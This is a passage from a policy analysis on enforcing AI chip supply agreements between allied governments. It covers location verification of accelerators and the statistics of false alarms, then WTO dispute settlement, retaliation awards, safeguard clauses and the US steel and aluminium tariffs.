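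Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, but still new, and say it provides little information while chips are in ships and warehouses. Their ratings are expert judgements, not measured error rates. According to work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

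Tests so far have been small. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) timed signals to one cloud machine from 30 places. The test rejected 9 of 11 false locations and accepted the true one. With only 11 trials, the underlying rejection rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%, and a single true location is too few to estimate how often the test accepts correct ones. The test placed the machine only within a circle of 3,168 km radius, which is enough to identify a continent. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using a chip. A country that breached an agreement by renting out its computing capacity would therefore pass every location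 check.

A check also has to establish that the right chip responded. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) reports a test in which researchers correctly matched chips to earlier readings 98.8% of the time with one reading and 100% with two. A second reading is an easy way to avoid wrongly accusing an ally.

When a system monitors many chips, a single failed check is weak evidence of a breach. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for timing replies over mobile networks, notes that any threshold based on honest replies will reject some honest chips. A system that checks 100,000 chips once a day and fails the slowest 0.1% of honest replies would flag about 100 honest chips every day. If it waited for three failures in a row, and failures were independent, it would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years. But a network fault can slow every chip in a building for days, so failures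 are not independent and false alarms would be more frequent. *5G CATS* proposes a sequential test that judges each chip on its accumulated misses, much like the running score in *Test-then-Punish*.

Products and laws for verifying chips are only now arriving. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, but Nvidia did not say what share of its chips this is or when the requirement would start. The attestation the tool relies on works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

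The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, whose text was not yet public (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act and lets it choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could carry them out (Newsroom America (2026), *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

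### From an alarm to a probability

Without measured rates, a ministry has to assume them. Suppose that d = 60% and p = 5%, as before, and that a partner deliberately breaches in 2% of quarters. Before any alarm, the odds of a breach in a given quarter are 1 to 49. An alarm is d/p = 12 times as likely after a breach as after compliance, so it multiplies those odds by 12.

- After one alarm the odds are 12 to 49, a probability of about 20%.
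- After two independent alarms they are 144 to 49, or about 75%.
- After one alarm and one independent source that shows nothing, the probability is about 9%.

The 2% starting probability of a breach is a guess, because nobody has published how often allies deliberately break supply promises. A single alarm makes a breach 57% likely if the starting probability is 10%, but only 6% likely if it is 0.5%. Two ministries with the same evidence can therefore reach different conclusions because they trust the partner differently.

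If a ministry monitors six independent sources, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, it will get at least one false alarm in 26% of the quarters when the buyer complies. If the probability of a breach is 2% before anyone checks, and one source raises an alarm while the other five don't, the probability falls to about 0.3%. That figure assumes each source had a 60% chance of detecting a breach. An inspector who never visited doesn't count as a source that raised no alarm, and an unfinished inspection is weak evidence either way. If buyers who cheat obstruct inspectors twice as often as honest buyers do, an unfinished inspection raises the probability of a breach from 2% to about 4%.

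The 75% figure assumes that the two alarms are independent. Let c be the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (the second always repeats the first). The chance that both sound is d[c + (1 − c)d] after a breach and p[c + (1 − c)p] after compliance.

| Correlation c | Probability of a breach after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 20% |

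Even a slight correlation between false alarms removes much of the value of a second alarm. False alarms are rare, so two seldom coincide by chance, and a shared cause can easily account for most cases in which they do. The diversion estimates are correlated because ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

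Diversion by private companies makes an alarm even weaker evidence that a government broke its word. Suppose smugglers set off the same alarm in 10% of quarters without the government's knowledge. The chance of an alarm in a quarter without a government breach (p) then rises from 5% to 14.5%, while the chance in a quarter with one (d) rises only from 60% to 64%. After one alarm, the probability of a government breach is about 8%.

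### What allies would have to show one another

If B tells A that its customs officers counted 80,000 accelerators, A has to rely on B's report. If officers from both countries count the crates together and sign one figure, the private signal becomes a public one, which permits the milder punishments in Park's model. A joint count also lowers p by removing some perception errors. Fleet Intelligence does not yet give allies a shared signal of this kind. Its data go to the operator and, through audits, to BIS, and Nvidia has announced no access for the government of the country where the chips are.

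Companies would have to disclose sensitive information to make the evidence more reliable. Avellar and Grunewald would have the buyer hand over its export licence, end-use statement, shipping logs, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers before an on-site inspection. To explain a shortfall, a supplier would have to go further and show how many chips it made and which customers received them, which would be useful to its competitors. An accredited auditor could examine these records and tell the two governments only whether the totals match, but no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a chip is in a permitted area without revealing where in that area it is.

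Intelligence is harder to share, because a report often reveals its source. Even inside BIS, some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export systems and work from spreadsheets that colleagues prepare. Allies could use secret information to choose which sites to inspect jointly, but base any finding only on what the inspectors saw. Some real breaches would then go unanswered because the inspectors could not confirm them, which lowers d.

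The partners may also disagree about how strong the case is. Suppose B has a secret tip as reliable as an ordinary alarm, and a joint inspection then raises an independent alarm. B puts the probability of a breach at 75%, while a panel that has seen only the inspection result puts it at 20%. B can close the gap only by revealing the tip.

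## WTO disputes: what measured retaliation achieved

The World Trade Organization gives governments an outside judge like the one in Park's model and limits how far the winner of a case may retaliate. Its disputes since 1995 are the largest record of measured retaliation between governments. A complaint usually concerns a tariff, subsidy or regulation that the accused government has published, so both sides know what it did and argue about whether the rules allow it and how much harm it caused. The record is good evidence on how judges measure harm and how governments react to a finding, but it helps little with another part of the chip problem, which is telling a breach from an accident.

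### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets a time limit for nearly every step.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments talk in private | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases |
| Panel | Usually three experts decide whether the measure breaks the rules | 9 months at most, from the decision to set up the panel to the published report |
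| Appeal | Three members of the Appellate Body review points of law | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Time to comply | The loser changes the measure | Normally up to 15 months |
| Compliance panel | The original panel rules if the two sides disagree about the change | 90 days |
| Request to retaliate | The winner may ask if the two have not agreed on compensation | From 20 days after the deadline for complying |
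| Arbitration under Article 22.6 | If the loser objects to the winner's figure, an arbitrator sets the amount | Within 60 days of the deadline for complying |

The Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, adopts reports and authorises retaliation unless every member objects, including the one that asked. The losing member therefore cannot block the result, as it could under the GATT. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, for the Netherlands against the United States in the 1950s. In exchange for the loss of this veto, Article 23 forbids members to decide for themselves that another has broken the rules, or to retaliate without permission. They must also wait while the arbitrator decides the amount of retaliation.

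If every step takes the time allowed and nobody asks for a compliance panel, about 31 months pass between the complaint and the right to retaliate. At a quarterly discount factor of δ = 0.95, a penalty ten quarters away has 60% of the weight of an immediate one. In practice the wait is longer. The WTO kept close to its timetable in its early years, but the Cato Institute (2019) found that it had since abandoned many of its time limits.

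The delay matters more because a government that loses a case has to end the breach but does not have to repair the harm it has already done (Vidigal 2022, *Remedies and Compliance*). If it complies by the deadline, it faces no penalty, which critics call the "three-year free pass". With the payoffs used so far, a breach that gains 2 a quarter for ten quarters is worth about 16 today, and a government that stops on the last permitted day keeps all of it. The procedure can shorten a breach, but the threat of retaliation alone gives a government no reason to avoid a temporary one.

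The deadlines also conflict, because the Dispute Settlement Body has to act on a request to retaliate within 30 days of the deadline for complying, but a compliance panel needs 90 days to decide whether the breach has ended. Governments usually settle this with a *sequencing agreement*, which puts the ruling on compliance first. Indonesia asked to retaliate over EU rules on palm oil before any such ruling, and the EU formally objected, according to its diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). On 15 June 2026 the two signed a sequencing agreement that suspended the arbitration (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026).

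### Harm, subsidy and the size of the response

The WTO has three standards for how large retaliation may be.

- **Equivalent.** In most disputes Article 22.4 applies the equivalence standard, under which retaliation must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the trade benefits that the winner lost.
- **Appropriate.** For subsidies that the rules prohibit outright, such as those tied to exports, the WTO's subsidies agreement allows "appropriate countermeasures", with a footnote that rules out disproportionate ones.
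- **Commensurate.** For other subsidies that harm a competitor, countermeasures must be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects".

Suppose a prohibited subsidy of $100 million costs the complaining country $20 million in sales and other countries $50 million. Retaliation equivalent to the complainant's loss would be $20 million. In three early cases on prohibited subsidies, arbitrators based "appropriate" retaliation on the value of the subsidy, which here would allow $100 million. In one of these cases, they let the EU retaliate for the full value of an American tax subsidy, although the subsidy had harmed other countries too. If each of those countries had claimed the same right, total retaliation would have been several times the subsidy. In 2009 the arbitrator in a cotton dispute based retaliation on harm again and allowed the complainant only its own share, which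 would be about $20 million in the example.

The choice matters because deterrence depends on the breaching government's gain, as the formula for L shows. The value of a subsidy measures that gain more closely than the harm to one foreign competitor does.

The rules also limit where a winner may retaliate. It should start in the same field as the violation, such as goods, and may move to services or intellectual property only if retaliating there is not practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough. This *cross-retaliation* is meant for winners that import too little from the loser for a tariff to hurt it. A country that buys all its accelerators from one ally and sells that ally nothing scarce would be in a similar position.

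### Sixteen awards and a seventeenth

Vidigal lists every dispute up to June 2022 in which a winner obtained the right to retaliate. The table follows his list and his account of the outcomes, and adds a 2025 award over olives.

| Dispute (losing government) | Winner | Award, millions a year | Retaliated? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-treated beef (EU), 1999 | US, Canada | $117; C$11 | Yes | Settlement |
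| Bananas (EU), 1999–2000 | US, Ecuador | $191; $202 | Yes, the US | EU changed its rules |
| Aircraft subsidies (Brazil), 2000 | Canada | C$344 | No | Tacit truce |
| Export tax breaks (US), 2002 | EU | $4,043 | Yes | US changed its law |
| Aircraft credits (Canada), 2003 | Brazil | $248 in all | No | Tacit truce |
| Anti-Dumping Act of 1916 (US), 2004 | EU | Sums that firms had to pay under the act | No | US changed its law |
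| Byrd Amendment (US), 2004 | EU and seven others | Share of payments under the law | Yes | US changed its law |
| Online gambling (US), 2007 | Antigua | $21 | No | No change |
| Cotton subsidies (US), 2009 | Brazil | $147 and $147, in two awards | No | Settlement |
| Meat labels (US), 2015 | Canada, Mexico | C$1,055; $228 | No | US changed its law |
| Tuna labels (US), 2017 | Mexico | $163 | No | US changed its rules |
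| Washing machines (US), 2019 | South Korea | $85, plus a formula | No | Partial change |
| Airbus subsidies (EU), 2019 | US | $7,497 | Yes | EU later retaliated too |
| Anti-dumping methods (US), 2019 | China | $3,579 | No | Overtaken by a tariff war |
| Boeing subsidies (US), 2020 | EU | $3,993 | Yes | Truce in 2021 |
| Anti-subsidy duties (US), 2022 | China | $645 | Not stated | Overtaken by a tariff war |
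| Olives (US), 2025 | EU | $14 | Authorised in December 2025 | Unresolved |

Vidigal writes that winners left their right to retaliate unused in more than 70% of these disputes, but his list shows retaliation in six of the 16, so the figure is nearer 60%. The losing government changed its conduct in six of the 16 disputes and settled in two more. Four of the six disputes with retaliation ended in a change of conduct or a settlement, compared with four of the ten without. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and a winner may hold back because it expects retaliation to fail. All the winners except Antigua, Ecuador and Chile belong to the G20 group of large economies, and the United States lost 11 of the 16 disputes.

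The Byrd Amendment award shows a way to keep a response proportional without returning to court. The amendment paid the proceeds of anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had asked for them. The arbitrators set each year's permitted retaliation at that year's payments multiplied by a fixed coefficient, so it rose and fell with the breach. Later awards have set formulas for possible future breaches. According to the WTO's *Arbitration Reports*, a July 2022 decision gave Canada a method for calculating retaliation if the United States again applied duties on the same unlawful basis.

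### Meat labels, cotton and aircraft

The dispute over meat labels is the clearest success for a measured threat. American law required shops to state where the animals behind their beef and pork were born, raised and slaughtered. Meat packers had to keep foreign animals apart, and many found it cheaper to buy fewer of them. Canada and Mexico won their WTO case against the rule, then won again after the United States revised it. On 7 December 2015 the arbitrators allowed them to retaliate by up to about $1 billion a year in total. Congress repealed the labelling rules for beef and pork within two weeks, before either country had raised a tariff. The timing strongly suggests that the threat caused the repeal. But the case had lasted seven years, and nobody repaid Canadian and Mexican ranchers for the sales they lost.

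Brazil's case over American cotton began in 2002. The United States had until 1 July 2005 to end a set of prohibited subsidies, but it kept one of them for another 13 months. Brazil asked for one-time retaliation of $350 million over the payments made after the deadline. The arbitrator refused because the programme had already ended, so the United States faced no retaliation for those payments.

A second programme, which guaranteed credit to foreign buyers of American farm goods, was still running. Brazil calculated retaliation in three categories, and the arbitrator accepted the categories but not the amounts.

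| Part of the harm (millions of dollars) | Brazil | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper interest for buyers | 237.4 | 25.3 |
| Extra exports to creditworthy buyers | 62.3 | 41.3 |
| Extra exports to buyers who could not otherwise borrow | 855.0 | 80.8 |
| Total | 1,154.7 | 147.4 |

Much of the cut came from counting only the harm to Brazil. The arbitrator estimated what the programme cost all foreign producers in each export market, then assigned Brazil a portion based on its share of that market. A second award allowed another $147.3 million for subsidies that lowered the world price of cotton. Brazil could also suspend American intellectual property rights if the permitted total passed a threshold.

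Brazil never retaliated. Instead, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid $300 million to close the case. The subsidies largely continued in the meantime. This comes close to efficient breach, in which a party pays compensation instead of complying, and it shows that two governments can treat an award as the price of continuing a violation. Other cotton exporters that had not sued received nothing.

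In the aircraft disputes, both the United States and the EU had broken the rules. Each began a case in 2004 over the other's support for its aircraft maker. In October 2019 the United States, which had estimated its loss at about $11 billion, won the right to retaliate on $7.50 billion of trade a year. According to the WTO award, it had asked to retaliate against European goods and non-financial services. The United States imposed duties of 10% on aircraft and 25% on goods such as wine, cheese and olives.

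The EU's award of $3.99 billion a year came only in October 2020. Both sides had broken the rules, but for a year only the United States could lawfully retaliate, because its case had finished first. According to the WTO decision, the United States objected that the EU had not followed the rules for choosing which sectors to target. The EU raised its own tariffs that November, and in June 2021 the two sides suspended all of the tariffs for five years. The Understanding states that governments should not link complaints and counter-complaints about separate matters. This keeps them from using an old grievance as a pretext for retaliation, but when two allies have each fallen short, it can let one punish the other while the other must wait for its own case to finish.

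### How far apart the estimates lay

Even after years of litigation, governments and arbitrators came to very different figures for the same harm.

| Dispute | Winner's request, millions a year | Award, millions a year | Award as a share of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | $3,443 | $21 | 0.6% |
| Washing machines | $711 | $85 | 12% |
| Cotton, export credits | $1,155 | $147 | 13% |
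| Anti-subsidy duties on Chinese goods | $2,400 | $645 | 27% |
| Meat labels, both winners | About $3,000 | About $1,000 | A third |
| Olives | About $30 | $13.6 | 45% |
| Anti-dumping methods, China | Over $7,000 | $3,579 | About half |

(The Chinese requests are from Space War's *WTO authorises Chinese tariffs on $3.6 bn in US goods* (2019) and the Third World Network.)

The losing governments estimated the harm at well below what the arbitrators allowed. The United States estimated Antigua's loss from US gambling laws at $500,000, about one seven-thousandth of what Antigua had claimed, and the harm from its meat labels at under $100 million. These figures come from advocates who expect the arbitrator to move them towards the middle, so the gaps exaggerate the real uncertainty about the harm.

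The United States imposed duties on Spanish table olives to offset EU subsidies to the farmers who grew the raw fruit. US law presumed that the whole subsidy passed through to the companies that processed the olives, and a WTO panel found this presumption unlawful. To measure the harm, an arbitrator had to decide how much would have passed through in a lawful investigation. The United States argued that the full subsidy would still have passed through, so the unlawful method had done no harm. The US trade office, USTR, added that the harm was at most $6.15 million a year even on the EU's assumptions. The EU sought about $30 million. The arbitrator rejected both scenarios and used a pass-through rate of 0% as a proxy, which gave $13.64 million, according to the news report *WTO* (Kanth, 2025).

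The disagreement was about what would have happened under compliance, so more trade data would not have settled it. The gambling award depended on a similar assumption. The arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only online betting on horse races to foreigners, which reduced Antigua's loss to a small fraction of its claim. An agreement that promises 100,000 accelerators a quarter avoids much of this problem because it fixes what a compliant supplier would have sent, though the partners would still have to agree what each missing chip was worth. A promise to "endeavor to provide access", as in the Pax Silica Declaration, leaves the arbitrator to decide both what a compliant supplier would have sent and what it was worth.

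Disagreement can also continue after the arbitrator sets the final figure. When the EU asked for its authorisation in December 2025, the United States replied that the arbitrator had measured harm to one member state, so the EU could retaliate only on goods related to Spain (WTO, 2025). The United States objected to this part of the decision but agreed with others (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting*, 2025).

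### Whether an award rebalances anything

If arbitrators cannot measure harm well, authorized retaliation may not be equivalent to the harm. Spamann (2006), in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, argues that awards are arbitrary for three independent reasons. Trade effects are a poor measure of what a breach costs a country. Arbitrators also measure the effects of the breach and of the retaliation differently. Finally, even by their own method, they miscalculate the harm so badly that the results mean little.

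An example illustrates the second point. Suppose a breach destroys $100 million of exports, and the winner may retaliate on $100 million of imports. If it imposes a 100% duty and the imports stop, both sides lose the same amount of exports. If it imposes a 25% duty and the imports fall by 40%, the loser gives up only $40 million of sales, although the winner has used its whole allowance. American duties in the Airbus case were closer to the 25% example, so they stopped much less than $7.5 billion of trade.

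Spamann also suggests, as a provocation, that arbitrators may average the two sides' figures. Later awards give little support to this. The olives award is close to the midpoint between the sides' figures of $30 million and zero, but in the gambling case the arbitrators allowed $21 million when the midpoint would have been about $1.7 billion.

Vidigal responds to the broader charge by arguing that retaliation was never meant to restore a balance. Countries that win disputes do not seek retaliation for its own sake. They agree to delays, keep negotiating after they have won, and, when they retaliate, target the loser's most politically powerful industries to press for a change of policy. On this view, the cap exists to stop retaliation from growing into a wider conflict, and a rough figure is enough as long as both sides accept it. Spamann himself acknowledges that the appearance of equivalence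 might help governments reach a political settlement.

Both views can be right, because random and systematic errors have different effects. If an arbitrator is as likely to set the penalty 50% too high as 50% too low, the expected penalty is correct, and it deters a government that weighs averages as well as an exact penalty would. Systematic errors are more serious, and the WTO system has several. Its rules exclude past harm, delay the penalty for years and allow duties that stop less trade than the award suggests, so the penalty is usually too small. For a chip agreement, error about the size of the harm is therefore more tolerable than error about whether a breach took place, which can punish a government that kept its word.

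### How often governments comply, and how quickly

Few WTO disputes reach arbitration over retaliation. Vidigal counts 535 complaints by the end of 2019, of which 205 led to a panel report, 34 to a report on compliance and 14 to arbitration over retaliation. He concludes that the earlier stages resolved more than 90% of disputes satisfactorily, through compliance or a settlement, reasoning that a dissatisfied winner could have taken the case further.

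That inference is too generous, since a country that wins a dispute may stop for other reasons. A small country may have nothing useful to withhold, and retaliation raises prices for its own consumers. Some breaches continue after the procedure ends and never appear in the list of awards. In November 2001 arbitrators determined how much the EU loses each year from an American copyright law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. In June 2026 the United States filed another status report on the law, numbered as the 246th addendum to the original, and the EU repeated that it wanted to resolve the case as soon as possible.

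The disputes that reach retaliation are a selected sample, and the selection works in the opposite direction. Persuasion, a ruling and a deadline had already failed in these disputes, usually because the measure had strong support at home. A 50% rate of change or settlement among them may understate how well the threat of retaliation works, since it leaves out governments that gave way earlier, perhaps because they feared retaliation. Nobody can observe what those governments would have done without the threat. The effect of retaliation therefore need not lie between 50% and 90%, because the two figures describe different groups of disputes and there is no comparison group without a WTO for either.

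The evidence on speed is firmer.

- The cotton case took seven years from complaint to award.
- The EU first complained about the olive duties in 2019, and the deadline for the United States to comply was 14 January 2023. A compliance review found against it in 2024, as DeAndreis, in *WTO Decision Backs Spain in Ongoing Table Olive Trade Dispute with U.S*, reports. The EU obtained its right to retaliate on 19 December 2025.
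- In China's case over anti-subsidy duties, the question of the amount went to arbitration on 28 October 2019. The award came on 26 January 2022, 27 months later, though the rules allow 60 days from the deadline for complying.

With a quarterly discount factor of δ = 0.95, a penalty six years away has 29% of the weight of an immediate one. Nvidia replaces its designs much more often than every six years, so a country denied accelerators in 2020 that won its case in 2026 would have won the right to respond over chips that nobody was still buying.

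### Since the appeals stopped

The WTO dispute procedure now often fails before it reaches retaliation. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since 11 December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of members. A panel report has no legal force until the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, and the body cannot adopt a report under appeal until the appeal ends. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the case by appealing, which leaves the winner with neither a deadline for the loser to comply nor a legal right to retaliate.

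The United States blocked the selection of Appellate Body members for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, introduced the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States refused again. It maintains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Members are also discussing whether to end the problem by abolishing appeals and making panel reports final.

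Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, some governments have agreed to take appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators and accept the result, as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body. Members include the EU, Japan, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines two awards by appeal arbitrators, one on Colombian duties on frozen fries and one on Turkish rules for medicines, as well as cases in which governments agreed to arbitration without joining. Colombia reported in December 2025 that it had changed its procedures to comply. The arrangement works among governments willing to accept arbitration, but it offers no remedy against those that are not, including the United States, whose companies design most AI accelerators.

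Retaliation without WTO authorisation has become common. The United States has put additional duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods after two investigations under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, in which American officials, rather than a WTO panel, judged Brazil's conduct. Brazil contends that the duties break the WTO's rules on settling disputes as well as its tariff rules. On 24 November the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel. It cannot block a second request, but if it loses the case, it can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which still has no members to hear appeals.

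Newer treaties deliberately allow more unilateral action. The "Phase One" trade agreement between the United States and China has no judge, and disputes go to more senior officials and then, if unresolved, to retaliation. The EU and the United Kingdom may each take "rebalancing measures" if the other's subsidies, labour standards or environmental rules diverge too far. Vidigal also describes a middle course in many regional agreements, which give the loser much less than 15 months to comply. After that deadline, the winner may retaliate if it believes the breach continues, and the loser can then ask a panel to decide whether the retaliation is excessive.

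This order removes most of the delay, but only because a panel has already found a breach. Where the breach itself is in doubt, as with 20,000 missing accelerators, retaliating first would bring back the false accusations that the judge was there to prevent. This order also needs a standard for what counts as excessive. In a dispute between Uruguay and Argentina over retreaded tyres, the court of the South American trade bloc Mercosur held that retaliation should be "sufficiently persuasive" to make the other state change its conduct. Because this standard is based on deterrence, it can permit retaliation that exceeds the harm suffered.

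## Safeguard clauses and security exceptions in practice

Every dispute described so far began with a claim that a government had broken a rule, but trade law also lets governments suspend their promises. A *safeguard* temporarily protects an industry against a surge of imports, after an investigation. The *security exception* covers measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and it requires no investigation, time limit or compensation. Since 2018 the United States has relied on the security exception to justify tariffs that its partners regard as safeguards.

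### The conditions for a safeguard

Article XIX of the GATT (1947) lets a government suspend a tariff promise if unforeseen developments, together with the promise itself, have raised imports so much that they cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. The Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, also requires the government to first hold a public investigation and show that imports, rather than another problem such as falling demand, are hurting the industry. The measure then applies to imports from every country except developing countries with a small share, as World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* (2026) explains.

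A safeguard may last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and a government must loosen it at regular intervals if it lasts more than a year. After a safeguard ends, the government must generally wait as long as the safeguard lasted before imposing another on the same product, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. The government must also notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards of each investigation and measure.

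Under Article 5 of the agreement, as printed in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a quota may not reduce imports below their average over the last three representative years unless the government clearly justifies a lower figure. A similar minimum for exports would protect a chip buyer less well than a steel mill. If A shipped 25,000 accelerators a quarter two years ago and 50,000 last year, and ships 100,000 now, the average is about 58,000, so A could withhold two fifths of its current deliveries and still comply.

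The government is also supposed to offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If talks fail to produce a deal within 30 days, the exporting countries may withdraw "substantially equivalent" concessions, which means raising tariffs on a similar value of trade. But Article 8.3 bars them from retaliating during the first three years if the measure conforms to the agreement and imports have risen in absolute terms, not merely as a share of a shrinking market. Beshkar interprets the bar as applying when a WTO panel has found the measure lawful. Article 8.3 does not specify who decides whether these conditions are met, and the EU has relied on its own reading of the import figures.

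### How often governments use safeguards, and how they fare

*A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, counts the safeguard investigations that WTO members have opened. Members opened 4 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 14 in 2025, and 21 in 2026 by June. The annual record is 34, in 2002. The new investigations cover goods from rice to doors, and the EU's covers electrical steel used in power transformers. Roughly half of all investigations since 1995 have led to a measure.

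Governments that had to defend a safeguard before the WTO nearly always lost. The Appellate Body ruled on six between 1999 and 2003 and found all of them unlawful. The first American safeguard on solar panels survived a Chinese challenge in 2021, but a panel ruled against the one on washing machines a few months later. Usually the investigation had failed to show that the surge in imports was unforeseen, or to separate the injury caused by imports from injury with other causes. Exporting countries presumably challenged the weakest and most damaging measures, so this record doesn't show that most safeguards were unlawful.

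### American steel, 2002–03

In June 2001 President George W. Bush's administration asked the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, to investigate steel imports. The commission found injury to US producers, and from 20 March 2002 Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% for three years and a day. He exempted several partners, including Canada and Mexico. Steel shut out of the United States went elsewhere, and the EU and others responded with their own steel safeguards, which helps to explain the record year.

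The EU adopted a retaliation regulation in June 2002 with two lists of American goods. The shorter list relied on Article 8.3, which bars retaliation for three years only if imports have risen in absolute terms. American imports of some steel products had not, so in the EU's view the bar did not protect the tariffs on them. The EU held this list back after Washington excluded more products from the tariffs. The longer list would take effect after a WTO ruling against the United States. The goods at risk were worth about $2.2 billion a year and included citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election.

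Eight WTO members brought complaints against the US steel tariffs. A panel ruled against the tariffs in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld its main findings on 10 November. Bush withdrew the tariffs on 4 December, six days before the WTO adopted the ruling and shortly before the EU's retaliatory duties were due to start. He said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. American companies that buy steel had also lobbied against them, but the date of the withdrawal is hard to explain without the threat of EU duties.

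As in the meat-label case, the threat ended the tariffs early, but they had already lasted more than 20 months, and the United States compensated nobody for the harm.

### Whether escape needs a price

Models of escape clauses imply that an exception is useless if governments give up nothing to use it, because every government will claim it. The WTO's three-year bar on retaliation seems to conflict with this. Pelc's *Making and bending international rules* asks how treaties can allow for unexpected events without inviting abuse. His article *Seeking Escape* (2009) argued that governments had largely stopped providing compensation when they used escape clauses. Instead, they had to show that their circumstances were exceptional, and this requirement served the purpose intended for compensation.

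Compensation had become difficult to arrange. Beshkar quotes the trade lawyer John Jackson, who wrote in 1997 that tariffs had fallen too far for governments to have much left to offer. The remaining high tariffs protected industries that were already complaining about imports. In the GATT years governments often avoided Article XIX and negotiated *voluntary export restraints*, under which the exporting country limited its own sales. Its companies then earned more on each item they sold, which Bagwell and Staiger describe as a form of cash payment from the importing country. Importing countries were therefore providing some compensation outside Article XIX. The 1995 agreement banned these restraints and suspended retaliation for three years, and Bagwell and Staiger express unease about both changes.

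The numbers partly fit both views. Governments invoked Article XIX a little over three times a year under the GATT, and have imposed safeguards about twice as often since 1995. The price theorists would expect that increase, but the WTO's larger membership and the loss of the old restraints may also help explain it. Use has remained limited, however, and members opened only four investigations in 2022. Governments have other reasons to avoid safeguards, since an investigation takes months, the measure offends every exporter at once, and the government will probably lose if anyone sues. Pelc's evidence is best read as showing that what a government gives up to escape its obligations need not go to the injured partner.

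Using a safeguard can also be too burdensome, as Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts, and a government will then look for another way out of its commitments. After its steel defeat, the United States opened no new global safeguard investigation until 2017, and it did not use the safeguard procedure when it next protected steel.

### Steel and aluminium tariffs as a security measure

Section 232 of the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In March 2018 President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. They took effect for the EU, Canada and Mexico on 1 June. The defence secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed only about 3% of American output of each metal, and had warned about the effect on allies.

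The EU and several other partners treated the tariffs as safeguards, regardless of what Washington called them, because the tariffs protected an industry against imports. If the tariffs were safeguards, Article 8 let exporters retaliate within months, without first winning a case. On 22 June 2018 the EU imposed duties on about €2.8 billion of American goods, including whiskey and motorcycles. It postponed duties on another €3.6 billion for three years, or until a WTO ruling if that came sooner, following the two-list method of 2002.

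Canada and Mexico reached a separate settlement with the United States in May 2019. If imports of steel or aluminium surged beyond their past volumes, the importing country could ask for talks and then impose a duty, and the exporting country would retaliate only in the same sector. In August 2020 the United States put a 10% duty on Canadian aluminium. Canada announced matching duties on C$3.6 billion of American aluminium products, and the United States withdrew its duty on 15 September, hours before Canada planned to act. The settlement had no judge, but it limited the response in advance and kept the dispute to one metal. It failed in March 2025, when new American tariffs covered Canada again.

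The dispute with the EU has gone through several rounds.

| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25% on steel, 10% on aluminium | Duties on €2.8 billion of goods |
| 2020 | Extends the tariffs to some products made from the metals | Adds further duties |
| January 2022 | Admits past volumes free of the tariffs, under quotas | Suspends its duties |
| March–June 2025 | Ends the quotas; raises the aluminium tariff to 25%, then both tariffs to 50% | Adopts new duties, then suspends them |
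| July–August 2025 | Agrees a general 15% ceiling on most EU goods | Adopts a €93 billion package, then suspends it |
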